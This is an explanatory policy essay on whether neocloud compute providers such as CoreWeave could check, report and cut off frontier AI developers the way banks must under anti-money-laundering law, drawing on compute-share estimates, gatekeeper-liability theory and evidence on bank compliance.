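# Neoclouds as enforcement points for frontier AI oversight

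## What are neoclouds, and how much frontier AI runs on them?

A neocloud is a company whose main business is renting out the specialized chips that AI needs. CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda are examples. They buy the chips, mostly with borrowed money, and install them in data centers. Some of their customers develop the most capable AI models, which raises the question of whether governments could require neoclouds to check their customers, report suspicious ones and cut off rule-breakers, as they already require banks to do. The answer depends partly on how much of the relevant AI work runs on neoclouds.

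These companies rent out compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. During training, chips process huge amounts of text and other data for weeks or months, adjusting the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. Running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task is called inference. The same chips can usually do both, and CoreWeave advertises that customers can switch its machines between the two.

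The basic unit of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A training run's size is its total FLOP, and a chip's speed is the number of FLOP it can perform per second. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI progress, lists the peak speed of Nvidia's widely used H100 chip as 1,979 trillion operations per second at 8-bit precision, a coarse but fast number format (*AI Chip Users Documentation*, 2026). Real workloads fall well short of the peak. Ten thousand H100s running at 40% of it for 90 days would perform about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI converts every other chip into "H100-equivalents" by comparing peak speeds, so a chip twice as fast counts as two. The conversion is rough because chips that excel at one type of task may do much worse at another (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, *Compute North vs. Compute South*).

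A frontier developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, trains the most capable AI models. A hyperscaler is a very large general cloud company (Amazon, Microsoft, Google or Oracle) that rents out AI chips alongside ordinary servers, storage and software. Google is both. Some companies fit neither label. SpaceX, for example, now owns the AI developer xAI and rents spare data center capacity to rival developers, but renting out chips is not its main business. "Compute provider" means any company that rents out AI chips, whatever else it does.

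### What a neocloud sells

Neoclouds mainly sell reserved clusters, which are thousands of chips wired together so that they can work on one job, reserved for a single customer for several years. CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* describes most of the company's business this way. Its customers sign take-or-pay contracts, which last about five years on average and require them to pay for the capacity whether or not they use it. CoreWeave also borrows against these contracts.

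Much of this capacity is bare metal, meaning that the customer's programs run directly on the hardware. A traditional cloud company instead installs a hypervisor on each machine, a layer of its own software that divides the machine among customers and keeps them apart. AI developers like bare metal because their programs run faster without that layer. It also means that the provider has less of its own software on the machines doing the work.

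CoreWeave also sells managed services on top of its machines. It runs Kubernetes for customers, which spreads work over many machines, and a version of Slurm, which many researchers use to schedule large jobs. Since buying Weights & Biases in 2025, it has also sold tools that developers use to log their training experiments. Customers can use all of these services or very few of them.

CoreWeave offers short on-demand rentals, where customers pay as they go, and many smaller firms earn most of their revenue this way. Marketplaces such as Vast.ai list machines that belong to others, so the firm that takes the customer's order may own none of the hardware. A frontier developer planning a year of training will want a reserved cluster, but a customer who needs a few hundred chips for a week, or who would rather not negotiate a contract, has many more providers to choose from.

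### The market in late 2026

In October 2023, Lehdonvirta and colleagues counted six hyperscale companies, three American and three Chinese, in a census of the world's public AI clouds, and judged that these made up the great majority of the market. At the end of that year, CoreWeave ran 10 data centers drawing about 70 megawatts. Two years later it had 43, drawing more than 850 megawatts. According to The Energy Mag, it had reached 1.5 gigawatts (1,500 megawatts) by the middle of 2026, with contracts for about 3.7 gigawatts in all. For scale, Epoch AI estimates that 1.9 gigawatts would power about 1.5 million average American homes. CoreWeave's revenue rose from $229 million in 2023 to $5.1 billion in 2025, and *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company expects at least $13 billion for 2026. At the end of September it carried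 about $46.9 billion of debt.

CoreWeave is by far the largest neocloud. The Information's *Why CoreWeave Is The Best Neocloud Buy* lists Amsterdam-based Nebius and Australia-based Iren among its main publicly traded rivals. Lambda and Nscale are private but preparing to go public. Estimates of the number of smaller providers vary. Epoch AI's *FAQ* on chip ownership mentions "at least dozens more", while Scott (2026), in *Reliability Tests Crown CoreWeave*, puts the total number of providers at about 200. The difference probably depends largely on how small a firm each source counts, since a firm with a single room of chips is still a compute provider. Gibson (2026), in *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds' finances are under pressure*, reported that analysts at the research firm GlobalData expect many of the weaker providers to merge or be sold.

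The consultancy Gartner describes "sovereign" neoclouds that guarantee by contract that data, operations or governance will stay inside one country, out of reach of foreign legal claims. Gibson (2026), in *Neocloud providers becoming a force in AI cloud market*, reported that description and Gartner's forecast that neoclouds will take 20% of a $267 billion AI cloud market by 2030. Any plan that relies on American rules to bind the whole industry has to account for firms that advertise being out of reach of such rules.

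CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, wrote to shareholders that nine of the ten leading model providers rely on its cloud. He did not name the ten in the letter or say how much computing they rent. A developer that rents a small cluster for one project would count the same as one that rents a whole campus. The claim is good evidence that neoclouds do business with nearly every known frontier developer, but weak evidence of how much of those developers' work runs on neoclouds.

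### How much frontier compute passes through them

The best public figures come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which estimates how much compute five leading developers were using in December 2025. The estimates are based on financial filings, analysts' reports, the developers' disclosures of electrical power, and Epoch AI's own study of large data centers.

| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents (90% range) | Main sources of the machines, including deals made in 2026 |
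|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave; also deals with Google and Amazon |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | Google's own |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | Amazon, Google; from 2026 also SpaceX and CoreWeave; commitments to Nscale and Lambda |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | Meta's own; rentals from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave since late 2025 |
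| SpaceXAI | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | SpaceX's own |

The middle estimates add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI account for a little over half of that, and they work mostly on chips their parent companies own. OpenAI and Anthropic, which own almost none of their hardware, account for the other 2.9 million, approximately. So even if every rented chip came from a neocloud, neoclouds would provide less than half of this frontier compute.

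Neoclouds actually carried far less, because Anthropic's suppliers in 2025 were mainly Amazon and Google, and Meta's rentals had barely begun. OpenAI was therefore the main source of frontier work on neoclouds, and CoreWeave was the main neocloud running it.

Nobody outside the companies knows how many of CoreWeave's chips OpenAI used, but CoreWeave's total capacity puts an upper limit on its share of frontier compute. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI imply roughly 900 H100-equivalents per megawatt. At that rate, CoreWeave's 850 megawatts would hold about 760,000 H100-equivalents, or 12% of the five developers' total. That limit would be 9% if the developers' true figures were all at the top of Epoch AI's ranges, and 18% if they were all at the bottom. CoreWeave's many customers outside this group lower the actual neocloud share, while smaller neoclouds raise it slightly. The calculation assumes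 that CoreWeave measures its power the way OpenAI does and has a similar mix of old and new chips. Allowing for all this, neoclouds probably provided between 5% and 15% of frontier compute at the end of 2025.

Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. An earlier Epoch AI post put the share at about two-thirds, so the estimate changes as the data improve. Neoclouds share the remaining 29% with Chinese companies, SpaceX, national laboratories and businesses that buy their own chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* states that the group has no comprehensive breakdown of the category "Other", which includes most neoclouds, so it is unclear how the 29% is divided.

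Epoch AI's usage estimates stop at December 2025, but the figure for late 2026 is probably higher. During 2026 Anthropic added CoreWeave as a supplier and, by GlobalData's count, committed about $45 billion to Nscale and $35 billion to Lambda. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites a report that Anthropic's compute spending would reach about $6 billion in the second quarter of the year. The two commitments equal more than three years of spending at that rate. But Anthropic will pay the money over the life of the contracts, and much of the capacity may not exist yet.

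One reason not to expect a dramatic shift, however, is that the hyperscalers' biggest customers are growing about as fast as the neoclouds. Epoch AI cites third-party forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. CoreWeave added nearly 500 megawatts in the second quarter, and two more quarters like that would bring it to about 2.5 gigawatts. That would be between a fifth and a quarter of the two developers' combined capacity, compared with about a quarter at the end of 2025. If the neoclouds' share is rising, it is because developers are giving them more of their business and because firms such as Nscale and Lambda are growing.

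A rule that bound only neoclouds would therefore affect nearly every known frontier developer but cover only a small part of the computing most of them do. A developer that disliked the rule could move its most sensitive training runs to a hyperscaler, or to its own data centers if it had any, and keep using the neocloud to serve customers.

### Who holds the contract

Counting chips can overstate a neocloud's position, because the neocloud may own the machines without dealing with the developer who uses them. Epoch AI notes that Microsoft gets some of its compute from neoclouds and then rents it out to its own customers.

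1. A property company builds a data center and leases it to CoreWeave. The lease covers the building, the power supply and perhaps the cooling.
2. CoreWeave fills the building with Nvidia chips and sells the whole capacity to Microsoft for five years, take-or-pay.
3. Microsoft adds the machines to its own cloud and rents them to OpenAI.
4. OpenAI's engineers log in and start a training run.

This chain is a composite of ordinary arrangements, and the real contracts are mostly confidential. It contains three contracts. The property company leases to CoreWeave, CoreWeave's customer is Microsoft, and OpenAI has a contract only with Microsoft. If the law required CoreWeave to identify its customer, CoreWeave would correctly name Microsoft, and a regulator would not learn that the developer was OpenAI.

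Cutting off the developer is similarly awkward. CoreWeave physically controls the building and could switch off the machines, but it would then fail to deliver what it sold to Microsoft, possibly without knowing whose work it had stopped. Microsoft could end OpenAI's access under its own contract and leave the machines running for somebody else. Rules could address this by placing the duty on whichever company has the contract with the final user, or by requiring every company in the chain to ask its customer who the final user is and pass the answer along.

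When OpenAI or Anthropic rents from CoreWeave directly, the chain is shorter and the neocloud holds the contract. In other cases, the developer never rents the machines. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all run other companies' models on their own clouds and sell access to them, and Epoch AI points out that the developer may have no operational control over that compute. A provider may also compete with the developer it rents to. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from SpaceX, which trains its own frontier models. Asking SpaceX to inspect Anthropic's work would mean asking a competitor to do it, which would not be true of CoreWeave.

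### Finding developers and checking them

People who want compute providers to be enforcement points tend to have one of two jobs in mind, and the numbers above have different implications for each.

The first is finding developers who hide. Suppose a company wants to train a powerful model without telling any government, or a developer in a country under export controls wants chips that it may not buy. It could rent through a shell company, or split the work among several providers so that no order looks large. The compute that matters here is what the five famous developers don't use. Epoch AI thinks that the five together probably used less than half of the world total at the end of 2025. It also estimates that a million H100-equivalents could support dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at once (GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading model in 2023). One such run would then need a few tens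 of thousands, well under 1% of the compute that the five weren't using. Much of that compute sits inside Google and Meta, where outsiders can't rent it, and a run at the 2026 frontier would need far more chips and be harder to conceal. Still, neoclouds are an obvious place for a hidden developer to look. To catch one, checks would have to cover small providers as well as large ones, because a developer that fails a check at CoreWeave can try another firm, and there may be 200 of them.

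The other job is checking well-known developers such as OpenAI. A regulator would want to know how large a training run is, whether it matches what the company declared, or whether the company is running a model it agreed to withhold. Small providers hardly matter here, since a handful of large ones supply nearly all the rented capacity. The provider needs some view of the work itself and must be willing to act against a customer worth billions of dollars. Even then, it would see only the work that runs on its own machines, which may be close to none of Google DeepMind's, since DeepMind works mostly on Google's own chips.

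## Why make a private firm police its customers?

Governments usually enforce a rule by punishing whoever breaks it. If a developer trained an AI model illegally, the government would ordinarily fine the company or prosecute the people running it, and would not involve the firm that rented it the chips. The argument for involving such firms in enforcement is forty years old and was first applied to lawyers and accountants.

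*Gatekeepers*, by the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman (1986), asks when the law should penalize people who could have prevented misconduct but neither committed it nor gained the most from it. Kraakman used the term "gatekeeper liability" for penalties on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation. His examples include accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. A dishonest company often needs an accountant's signature before anyone will lend to it, so an accountant who refuses to sign can stop the fraud. In most such cases the law also punishes the wrongdoer.

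### When it works

Kraakman didn't think every useful bystander should become a gatekeeper. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, which applies the theory to internet companies, quotes his four conditions:

1. The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty on the wrongdoer deters it. The wrongdoer may be impossible to find, for example, or have no money to pay a fine. A shell company that trains a model and then dissolves has little to fear from a court.
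2. The gatekeeper lacks adequate private reasons to act. A neocloud already checks whether a customer can pay, because it loses money otherwise. It has no similar reason to care what the customer trains.
3. The gatekeeper can and will prevent the misconduct reliably, "regardless of the preferences and market alternatives of wrongdoers." If the wrongdoer can go to another supplier, or manage without one, a refusal achieves little.
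4. Legal rules can induce the gatekeeper to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost.

Kraakman also considered the burden on innocent third parties, because honest clients find it harder to deal with a gatekeeper who must be suspicious of everyone. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017) argues that gatekeeper liability is justified only if, together with penalties on individuals and companies, it deters wrongdoing at lower cost than the alternatives would. This is hard to show. A neocloud could satisfy all four conditions and still be a worse choice than a regulator that questions the developer directly.

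Gatekeepers also differ in what they do. In Zittrain's summary of Kraakman, a whistleblower tells the authorities about misconduct it detects. A bouncer refuses to deal with people who fail some simple test. A chaperone has a long, close relationship with the client and can watch and influence the client's behavior, as an auditor can.

Finding a hidden developer is mostly a matter of screening customers before they get access to chips, while checking a known developer such as OpenAI requires monitoring it over time. A marketplace that rents out chips by the hour could do little more than screen. CoreWeave's five-year contracts give it the long relationship that monitoring needs, but it may not learn much from that relationship when the customer rents bare-metal servers.

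Badly written rules could discourage neoclouds from monitoring their customers, as two early internet cases illustrate. In 1991, a court declined to hold the online service CompuServe responsible for a defamatory newsletter because it believed CompuServe couldn't screen what its users uploaded. Four years later, another court held a rival service, Prodigy, to a stricter standard because it did screen its users' posts. Zittrain notes that the second court recognized that Prodigy might respond by becoming more passive. Congress soon overrode the decision, but neoclouds could face the same incentive. If a neocloud were liable only for what it knew about its customers, it could reduce its liability by knowing less, and selling bare metal already makes that easy.

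### Reputation as a substitute for law

Some gatekeepers seem to need no law to keep them honest. *Why Do Auditors Fail?* (Coffee, 2019) describes gatekeepers that vouch for a company to investors who can't check its statements themselves. Investors rely on an auditor's reputation for honesty, which the auditor has built over decades and many clients, so it would be foolish to risk that reputation for one client's fee. Frank Easterbrook, an American judge, wrote in 1990 that it would be "irrational" for accountants to join in a client's fraud.

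John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia University, thinks this argument overlooks who hires the auditors. Auditors serve investors, but managers choose them, and managers may prefer an undemanding audit. Auditors who understand this will compete by cutting costs rather than by finding more problems. Coffee cites an international group of audit regulators whose members found deficiencies in 40% of the audits they inspected in 2017. A deficient audit doesn't necessarily miss a fraud, but the figure is hard to reconcile with the idea that audit firms guard their reputations above everything else.

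The law changes this calculation too. Coffee's *Understanding Enron* argues that during the 1990s, auditors' expected legal cost of going along with dishonest managers fell while the benefits rose. More companies then had to correct their published earnings. The problem extends beyond auditors. *Intermediaries Revisited* describes accusations of laxity and self-dealing against even the most established certifiers, and points to the failures of the credit rating agencies in the 2008 financial crisis.

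Reputation probably gives neoclouds even less reason to police their customers than it gives auditors. Investors want auditors to be strict, even if managers don't. A neocloud doesn't vouch for its customers to anybody, and those customers value speed, reliability and discretion, so a neocloud known for reporting them to the government would probably lose business. Kraakman's second condition, that private incentives to enforce are inadequate, therefore looks easy to meet. But this makes the third condition, reliable enforcement, harder to meet, because a firm with no private reason to enforce a rule may enforce it badly when the law requires it to.

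### How the idea reached AI

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) was the first detailed proposal of this kind for AI, though Microsoft had already called for something similar. The immediate problem was a gap in American export controls. Since October 2022 the controls had restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips over the internet, and American cloud companies had no duty to verify their customers' identities. Egan and Heim also saw an opportunity in rentals, because a provider can end one at any time, while a government can't recall a chip after export.

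They borrowed the solution from banks. The scheme would work as follows:

1. The government sets a threshold, measured in total FLOP. Egan and Heim suggested starting at the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, which was then Anthropic's leading model. They expected this to catch only a handful of models at first, and wanted regular reviews of the threshold.
2. The provider adds up each customer's use. It already bills by the chip-hour, and it can convert chip-hours into FLOP without seeing the customer's code or data. Warnings go off at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold.
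3. A customer approaching the threshold must identify itself. It supplies proof of incorporation, a registered address and a list of directors. It also names its beneficial owners, meaning anyone who holds at least 25% of the company or otherwise has substantial control over it, and describes in outline what the compute is for. The provider checks these details against government registries. If the customer reaches the threshold before completing the checks, the provider cuts off access.
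4. The provider keeps a general watch on usage. It might notice that an order has grown well beyond the stated project, or that a customer who claimed only to be running a finished model seems to be training one.
5. The provider compares the customer with "high-risk" profiles that the government has written, and reports any match. Warning signs could include unclear funding, network traffic from a country of concern, or a place on the US Entity List of restricted organizations. Another would be a request for far more compute than today's leading models need. A new unit in the Department of Commerce would run the scheme.
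6. The provider keeps records of the large amounts of compute it has supplied or refused, in case investigators need them. The government can order it to pause or stop serving a customer that breaks the rules, and can fine a provider that ignores its duties.

Suppose the threshold were 10^26 FLOP, and a customer rented 10,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed. The first warning would come after about 73 days and the second after 117, and the customer would cross the threshold on day 147. In practice the provider would know much earlier, because a customer has to negotiate a contract to rent 10,000 chips. Egan and Heim expected most customers either to pass the threshold from the outset or to stay far below it.

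Under this scheme the government would hear only about large customers that matched a profile, and most of the warning signs concern foreign ties or hidden ownership. The design therefore suits finding hidden developers better than overseeing known ones. A known developer such as OpenAI could easily prove its identity, and of the listed warning signs, only an unusually large request would be likely to give the government any information about its work. Egan and Heim suggested that the same checks could confirm that a developer followed safety rules, if those rules became mandatory, but they acknowledged that providers would struggle to verify customers' stated plans.

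A hidden developer could still split its work among providers, as some bank customers split large cash deposits to avoid notice. Egan and Heim proposed that providers share information, perhaps using a cryptographic method that lets two firms find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest. American competition law might restrict such exchanges between rivals, so Egan and Heim asked the government to clarify what it would allow.

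### Four jobs for a compute provider

The following year, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, broadened the proposal from identity checks to four roles.

| Role | What the provider does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protects the customer's models and data | Guards its buildings and network so that thieves can't copy a finished model |
| Record keeper | Keeps basic data on who used how much compute | Helps investigators trace who developed an AI system that caused harm |
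| Verifier | Actively checks what customers say about their work | Tests a developer's claim that it trained several small models rather than one large model that it should have reported |
| Enforcer | Limits or withdraws access | Refuses a large cluster until the developer proves that it has notified the government of its training run |

Heim and colleagues distinguish reporting from record keeping. A provider could keep records for years and hand them over only under a warrant, or the law could require it to report every large training run in advance. They also distinguish verification from enforcement. A government might use its own intelligence to order a cutoff, while a breach discovered by the provider might lead to a fine instead of a cutoff.

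In Kraakman's terms, the enforcer can be a bouncer and the verifier is closer to a chaperone. A duty to report makes the provider a whistleblower. The securer differs because it protects the customer from outsiders, which the customer usually wants. Resistance is more likely when the provider has to check or restrict the firm that pays it. Heim and colleagues judged most of these jobs technically feasible, but found that providers couldn't verify details such as the training data without direct access to the customer's code or data.

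Both papers focused mainly on hyperscalers. Egan and Heim expected the burden to be manageable partly because it would fall on companies such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon, which had plenty of money and staff. Heim and colleagues wrote that the most advanced AI research was taking place at hyperscalers or in partnership with them. That focus was reasonable at the time, when CoreWeave was still small, but neither paper was meant to show that a company that relies on debt and a few very large contracts would do these jobs well.

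### Is compute still a good place to intervene?

Heim and colleagues gave several reasons for focusing oversight on compute rather than the other ingredients of AI. Large clusters of chips are easy to detect, their owners can exclude people from using them, anyone with the right records can measure how much work they do, and only a few companies make the chips. An algorithm has none of these advantages, because a person can copy it or remember it and use it elsewhere.

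The main objection is that developers need less and less compute to reach a given level of ability. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the requirement falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a model needs 10^26 FLOP today, an equally capable model would need about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP in three years at the slow end of that range, which 1,000 H100s could supply in under two months. At the fast end, a single H100 could supply the necessary compute in about a week. The estimates differ too much to support a forecast, but even at the slow rate, many small providers could supply enough compute.

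Developers can also gain capability without training a model from scratch. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model with further training, typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for the original training. Developers can also get better answers from a finished model by letting it work for longer. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that this might let a model trained with 10^24 FLOP match one trained with 10^26. A threshold on training compute would not capture that gain.

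Openly released models present a further difficulty because there may be no compute provider to refuse service. Barnett points out that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Once its developer publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone with a suitable machine can download and use them. Zittrain saw a similar problem in file sharing, where newer software let people exchange music directly and left no central website for a court to shut down. Ansari reports the argument that efficient open models have already made control through cloud companies partly obsolete.

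The usual reply is that efficiency also helps the companies with the most compute. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that the same improvements make larger training runs more productive, so developers with large clusters should stay ahead of those with small ones. They can then use their stronger models to build defenses before weaker developers catch up. On this view, a government needs to oversee whichever models are most capable at the time, but doesn't have to keep older capabilities scarce forever.

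I think this reply succeeds for one kind of danger and not for another.

Oversight of large clusters remains useful against risks from the newest and most capable models for as long as those models need large clusters. But it can only delay the spread of a fixed ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. That ability will eventually reach people with little compute, and much then depends on whether defenses are already in place.

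Egan and Heim anticipated part of this. They expected that better algorithms might force the government to lower the threshold, and that stronger defenses might allow it to raise it again. But each reduction brings in more customers and more small providers, and the scheme was supposed to be cheap because it covered few of them. The objection is therefore strongest against using the scheme to find hidden developers, who may be content with a model somewhat behind the best. It matters less for checking OpenAI or Anthropic, whose largest training runs still need enormous clusters. Barnett, who worries that governments are running out of time, also notes that most of the world's AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centers.

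### What neoclouds would have to show

Kraakman's first condition is met if direct penalties on developers are too weak. That seems likely for a shell company, but it's less obvious for a famous developer with offices, assets and executives whom a court can reach.

The second question is whether neoclouds already have their own reasons to check customers, and whether those reasons go beyond getting paid. The third, probably the hardest, is whether a neocloud could stop an unwilling customer that might move to a hyperscaler or might provide most of the neocloud's income. The answer to the fourth depends on what a provider can learn about a customer's identity and work, and on how much checking would burden the provider and the many customers who have done nothing wrong.

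## How do banks carry this duty, and how well has it worked?

Banks are the longest-running test of whether private firms can police their customers. In the United States, their duties come from the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which limits the secrecy of bank accounts. At first the Act mostly required banks to keep records and report large cash transactions. *Anti-Money Laundering* (Judge and Kashyap, 2024) traces how Congress and the Treasury Department kept adding to it, first to fight the drug trade and then, after September 11, 2001, to fight terrorism. The Act's main target is money laundering, or moving the proceeds of crime so that they appear to come from a lawful source.

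### One customer's path through the bank

Suppose Harbor Motors, a used-car exporter, applies for an account at a bank in New Jersey. The bank collects the company's name, address and tax number and confirms that the company exists. Under a 2016 Treasury rule, the bank must also require the company to name its beneficial owners, by the same 25% test that Egan and Heim proposed for compute customers, and one person who controls it. The bank checks those people's identities, but it can take the company's word that they are the owners unless it has reason to doubt it.

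Next, the bank rates the customer's risk. A used-car exporter would probably score higher than a dentist, because it handles cash and moves money across borders. The bank asks higher-risk customers more questions at the start and monitors them more closely later.

Once the account is open, software monitors its transactions. If Harbor Motors deposits $12,000 in cash in a day, the bank files a currency transaction report, which is automatic above $10,000 and implies no suspicion. If it deposits $9,500 on each of eight days, no cash report is due, but the software will probably raise an alert, because criminals often split deposits to stay under the limit, which is itself a crime. An analyst then reviews the account, perhaps asks for invoices, and either closes the alert or escalates it. If the bank still suspects a crime and at least $5,000 is involved, it must file a suspicious activity report,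 normally within 30 days.

The bank sends the report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a unit of the Treasury, and doesn't have to prove anything. The economist Előd Takáts points out in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2006) that the word "suspicious" is vague on purpose, so that launderers can't learn the rule and stay just inside it. The law protects the bank from lawsuits over the report and forbids the bank to tell Harbor Motors about it.

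The bank may keep the account open after filing, and may even complete the payment it reported. BuzzFeed News, which investigated leaked reports in 2020, described this as a loophole because a bank can report a suspicious payment and still profit from it. Investigators do sometimes want an account to stay open so that they can trace the money. But these reports, the most famous part of the system, are tips to the police and do not by themselves stop a payment or close an account.

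### Who makes banks comply

A bank can't operate without a charter, a state or federal license that the authorities can revoke. They are reluctant to revoke a large bank's charter because closing the bank would hurt depositors and perhaps other banks. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, relay the argument that revocation suits small offenders better than large ones.

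Examiners matter more from day to day. The largest banks have resident examiners, government staff who work at the bank all year, and smaller banks get regular visits. Examiners can read the bank's files, including its suspicious activity reports, and ask why an analyst closed a particular alert. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, found that regulators cited about 23% of the banks they supervised for violations each year between 2015 and 2018 (*Anti-Money Laundering*, GAO, 2020). Few of these violations were serious enough that the bank risked formal action.

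FinCEN writes the rules, stores the reports and can impose fines. According to its *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), 464 law enforcement, regulatory and security agencies could search its database directly that year. Investigators also meet in teams to review new reports and assign leads. The Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax agency, says its criminal investigators take part in such teams in 94 federal court districts.

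The law is less effective where this supervision is missing. Money-transfer firms have many of the same duties as banks, but FinCEN leaves their supervision to the IRS, and Judge and Kashyap cite reports that this supervision is far from effective. They think banks comply better because regulators watch them more closely. FinCEN told cryptocurrency firms in 2013 that the existing rules covered them too, but their compliance seems to have stayed very low for years, probably because enforcement was rare.

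Neoclouds have no charter and no resident examiners. If Congress gave them banks' duties without banks' supervision, money-transfer firms would be a better guide to the result than banks.

### What investigators do with the reports

Banks and other firms filed just over 60,000 suspicious activity reports in 1996. In the 2025 fiscal year they filed 4.8 million, along with 21.5 million cash reports.

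FinCEN counts 63.9 million searches of this material in a year, but more than 61 million came from agencies that search the data through their own systems. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that such counts don't show what the searches achieved. It repeats a story from a former FinCEN director, who was delighted to hear that the FBI used the data but then learned that agents valued it as a source of verified names and addresses.

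Figures from IRS criminal investigators are more informative. Of the cases they opened in the 2025 fiscal year, 88.6% had at least one report about the main subject, but only 11.7% of their investigations began with a report of any kind. About nine in ten of those began with a suspicious activity report, so roughly one investigation in ten started because a bank or other firm raised a suspicion. The 88.6% figure is harder to interpret because, with more than 26 million reports arriving each year, many people who run cash businesses will have one on file whether or not it is useful.

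When GAO surveyed 5,257 staff at six federal agencies, about 72% said they had used the reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. FinCEN's own user survey is more favorable, with about nine in ten respondents saying the data helped them find new leads. But FinCEN warns that the low response rate may limit the survey's usefulness. People who had given up on the database were also probably less likely to answer.

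Most of what banks report goes unused. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that law enforcement used FinCEN's portal to open 5.4% of the cash reports from 2014 to 2023. The $10,000 reporting threshold dates from 1972 and has never risen with inflation. If it had, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023, and banks would have filed at least 90% fewer cash reports. A FLOP threshold would go out of date even sooner, because the amount of compute that counts as unusual changes much faster than the value of a dollar.

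An unread report may still prove useful, since nobody knows in advance which customer the police will ask about. The bigger weakness is that banks rarely learn which reports helped. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) attributes this to law enforcement agencies, which usually don't track whether the reports were useful, so FinCEN has little to pass on. Without feedback on quality, a bank will tend to judge its work by whether examiners complain.

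### How much criminal money does the system catch?

The best-known estimates of how much illicit money authorities capture are very low. Judge and Kashyap cite two of them. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime suggested 0.2% in 2011, and Europol, the European Union's police agency, put the figure at 1.1% in 2016. Ronald Pol, in *Anti-money laundering* (2020), estimates less than 0.1% and asks in the subtitle whether this is "the world's least effective policy experiment". By Pol's figures, given in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), authorities recover about $3 billion of an estimated $3 trillion in criminal funds each year, while banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance.

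These numbers are less reliable than people tend to assume. Authorities know roughly how much they seize, but estimates of the total amount of criminal money are largely guesswork, and Pol acknowledges in the abstract that the data are poorly validated. The cost figure is also uncertain. An annual survey by LexisNexis, which sells compliance services, put worldwide spending at $274 billion in 2022, but that covers all financial-crime compliance, much of which would continue without the laundering rules.

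Seizures are also an odd measure of success, because deterrence leaves less dirty money in the banks to find. If the rules deterred every criminal from using banks, authorities would seize nothing and the system would score zero.

Still, even if the true share were ten times Pol's figure, about 99% of criminal money would escape seizure. Other evidence also suggests that a lot gets through. In 2009 the IRS offered reduced penalties to taxpayers who admitted to hidden foreign accounts. More than 100,000 people eventually came forward under this and related programs and paid over $11 billion in back taxes, interest and penalties. Judge and Kashyap conclude that the system is clearly better than no rules but falls far short of what it could achieve. That seems right, although nobody has measured how much crime it deters.

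### Asking for an anonymous company

A more direct test is to pose as a suspicious customer. The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman did this with shell companies, which have no real business of their own but can hold bank accounts and property. International standards set by the Financial Action Task Force, which the leading economic powers created in 1989, require that the authorities be able to trace every such company to its real owner.

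For the first experiment, in 2010 and 2011, the researchers found 3,773 firms that form companies for clients. They invented 21 consultants with common names from different countries and sent 7,146 emails asking what a company would cost and which identity documents the firm needed. They randomly varied the consultant's nationality and story so that some customers looked much riskier than others. They ran a similar experiment a decade later, and *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) compares the results.

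| Firm's response | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refused | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Asked for a certified identity document | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Asked for an uncertified document | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Asked for no identity document | 8.7% | 10.0% |

A determined customer needed about 11 approaches to be offered an untraceable company in the first round and about 10 in the second. The difference is too small to mean much, especially since the two rounds used different pools of firms. But there is no sign of improvement over a decade in which many countries tightened their rules.

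The United States did especially badly. Only 660 of 2,996 approaches there got a reply, and 274 of those replies offered a company without asking for identification. But American company-formation firms had few legal duties to check customers, so their results mostly show how firms behave without such duties. Tax havens, which had tightened their rules under foreign pressure, did much better, so it seems rules can change behavior when someone powerful insists on them. A customer there needed more than 25 approaches to be offered a company without identification, compared with about 10 across the wealthy countries of the OECD.

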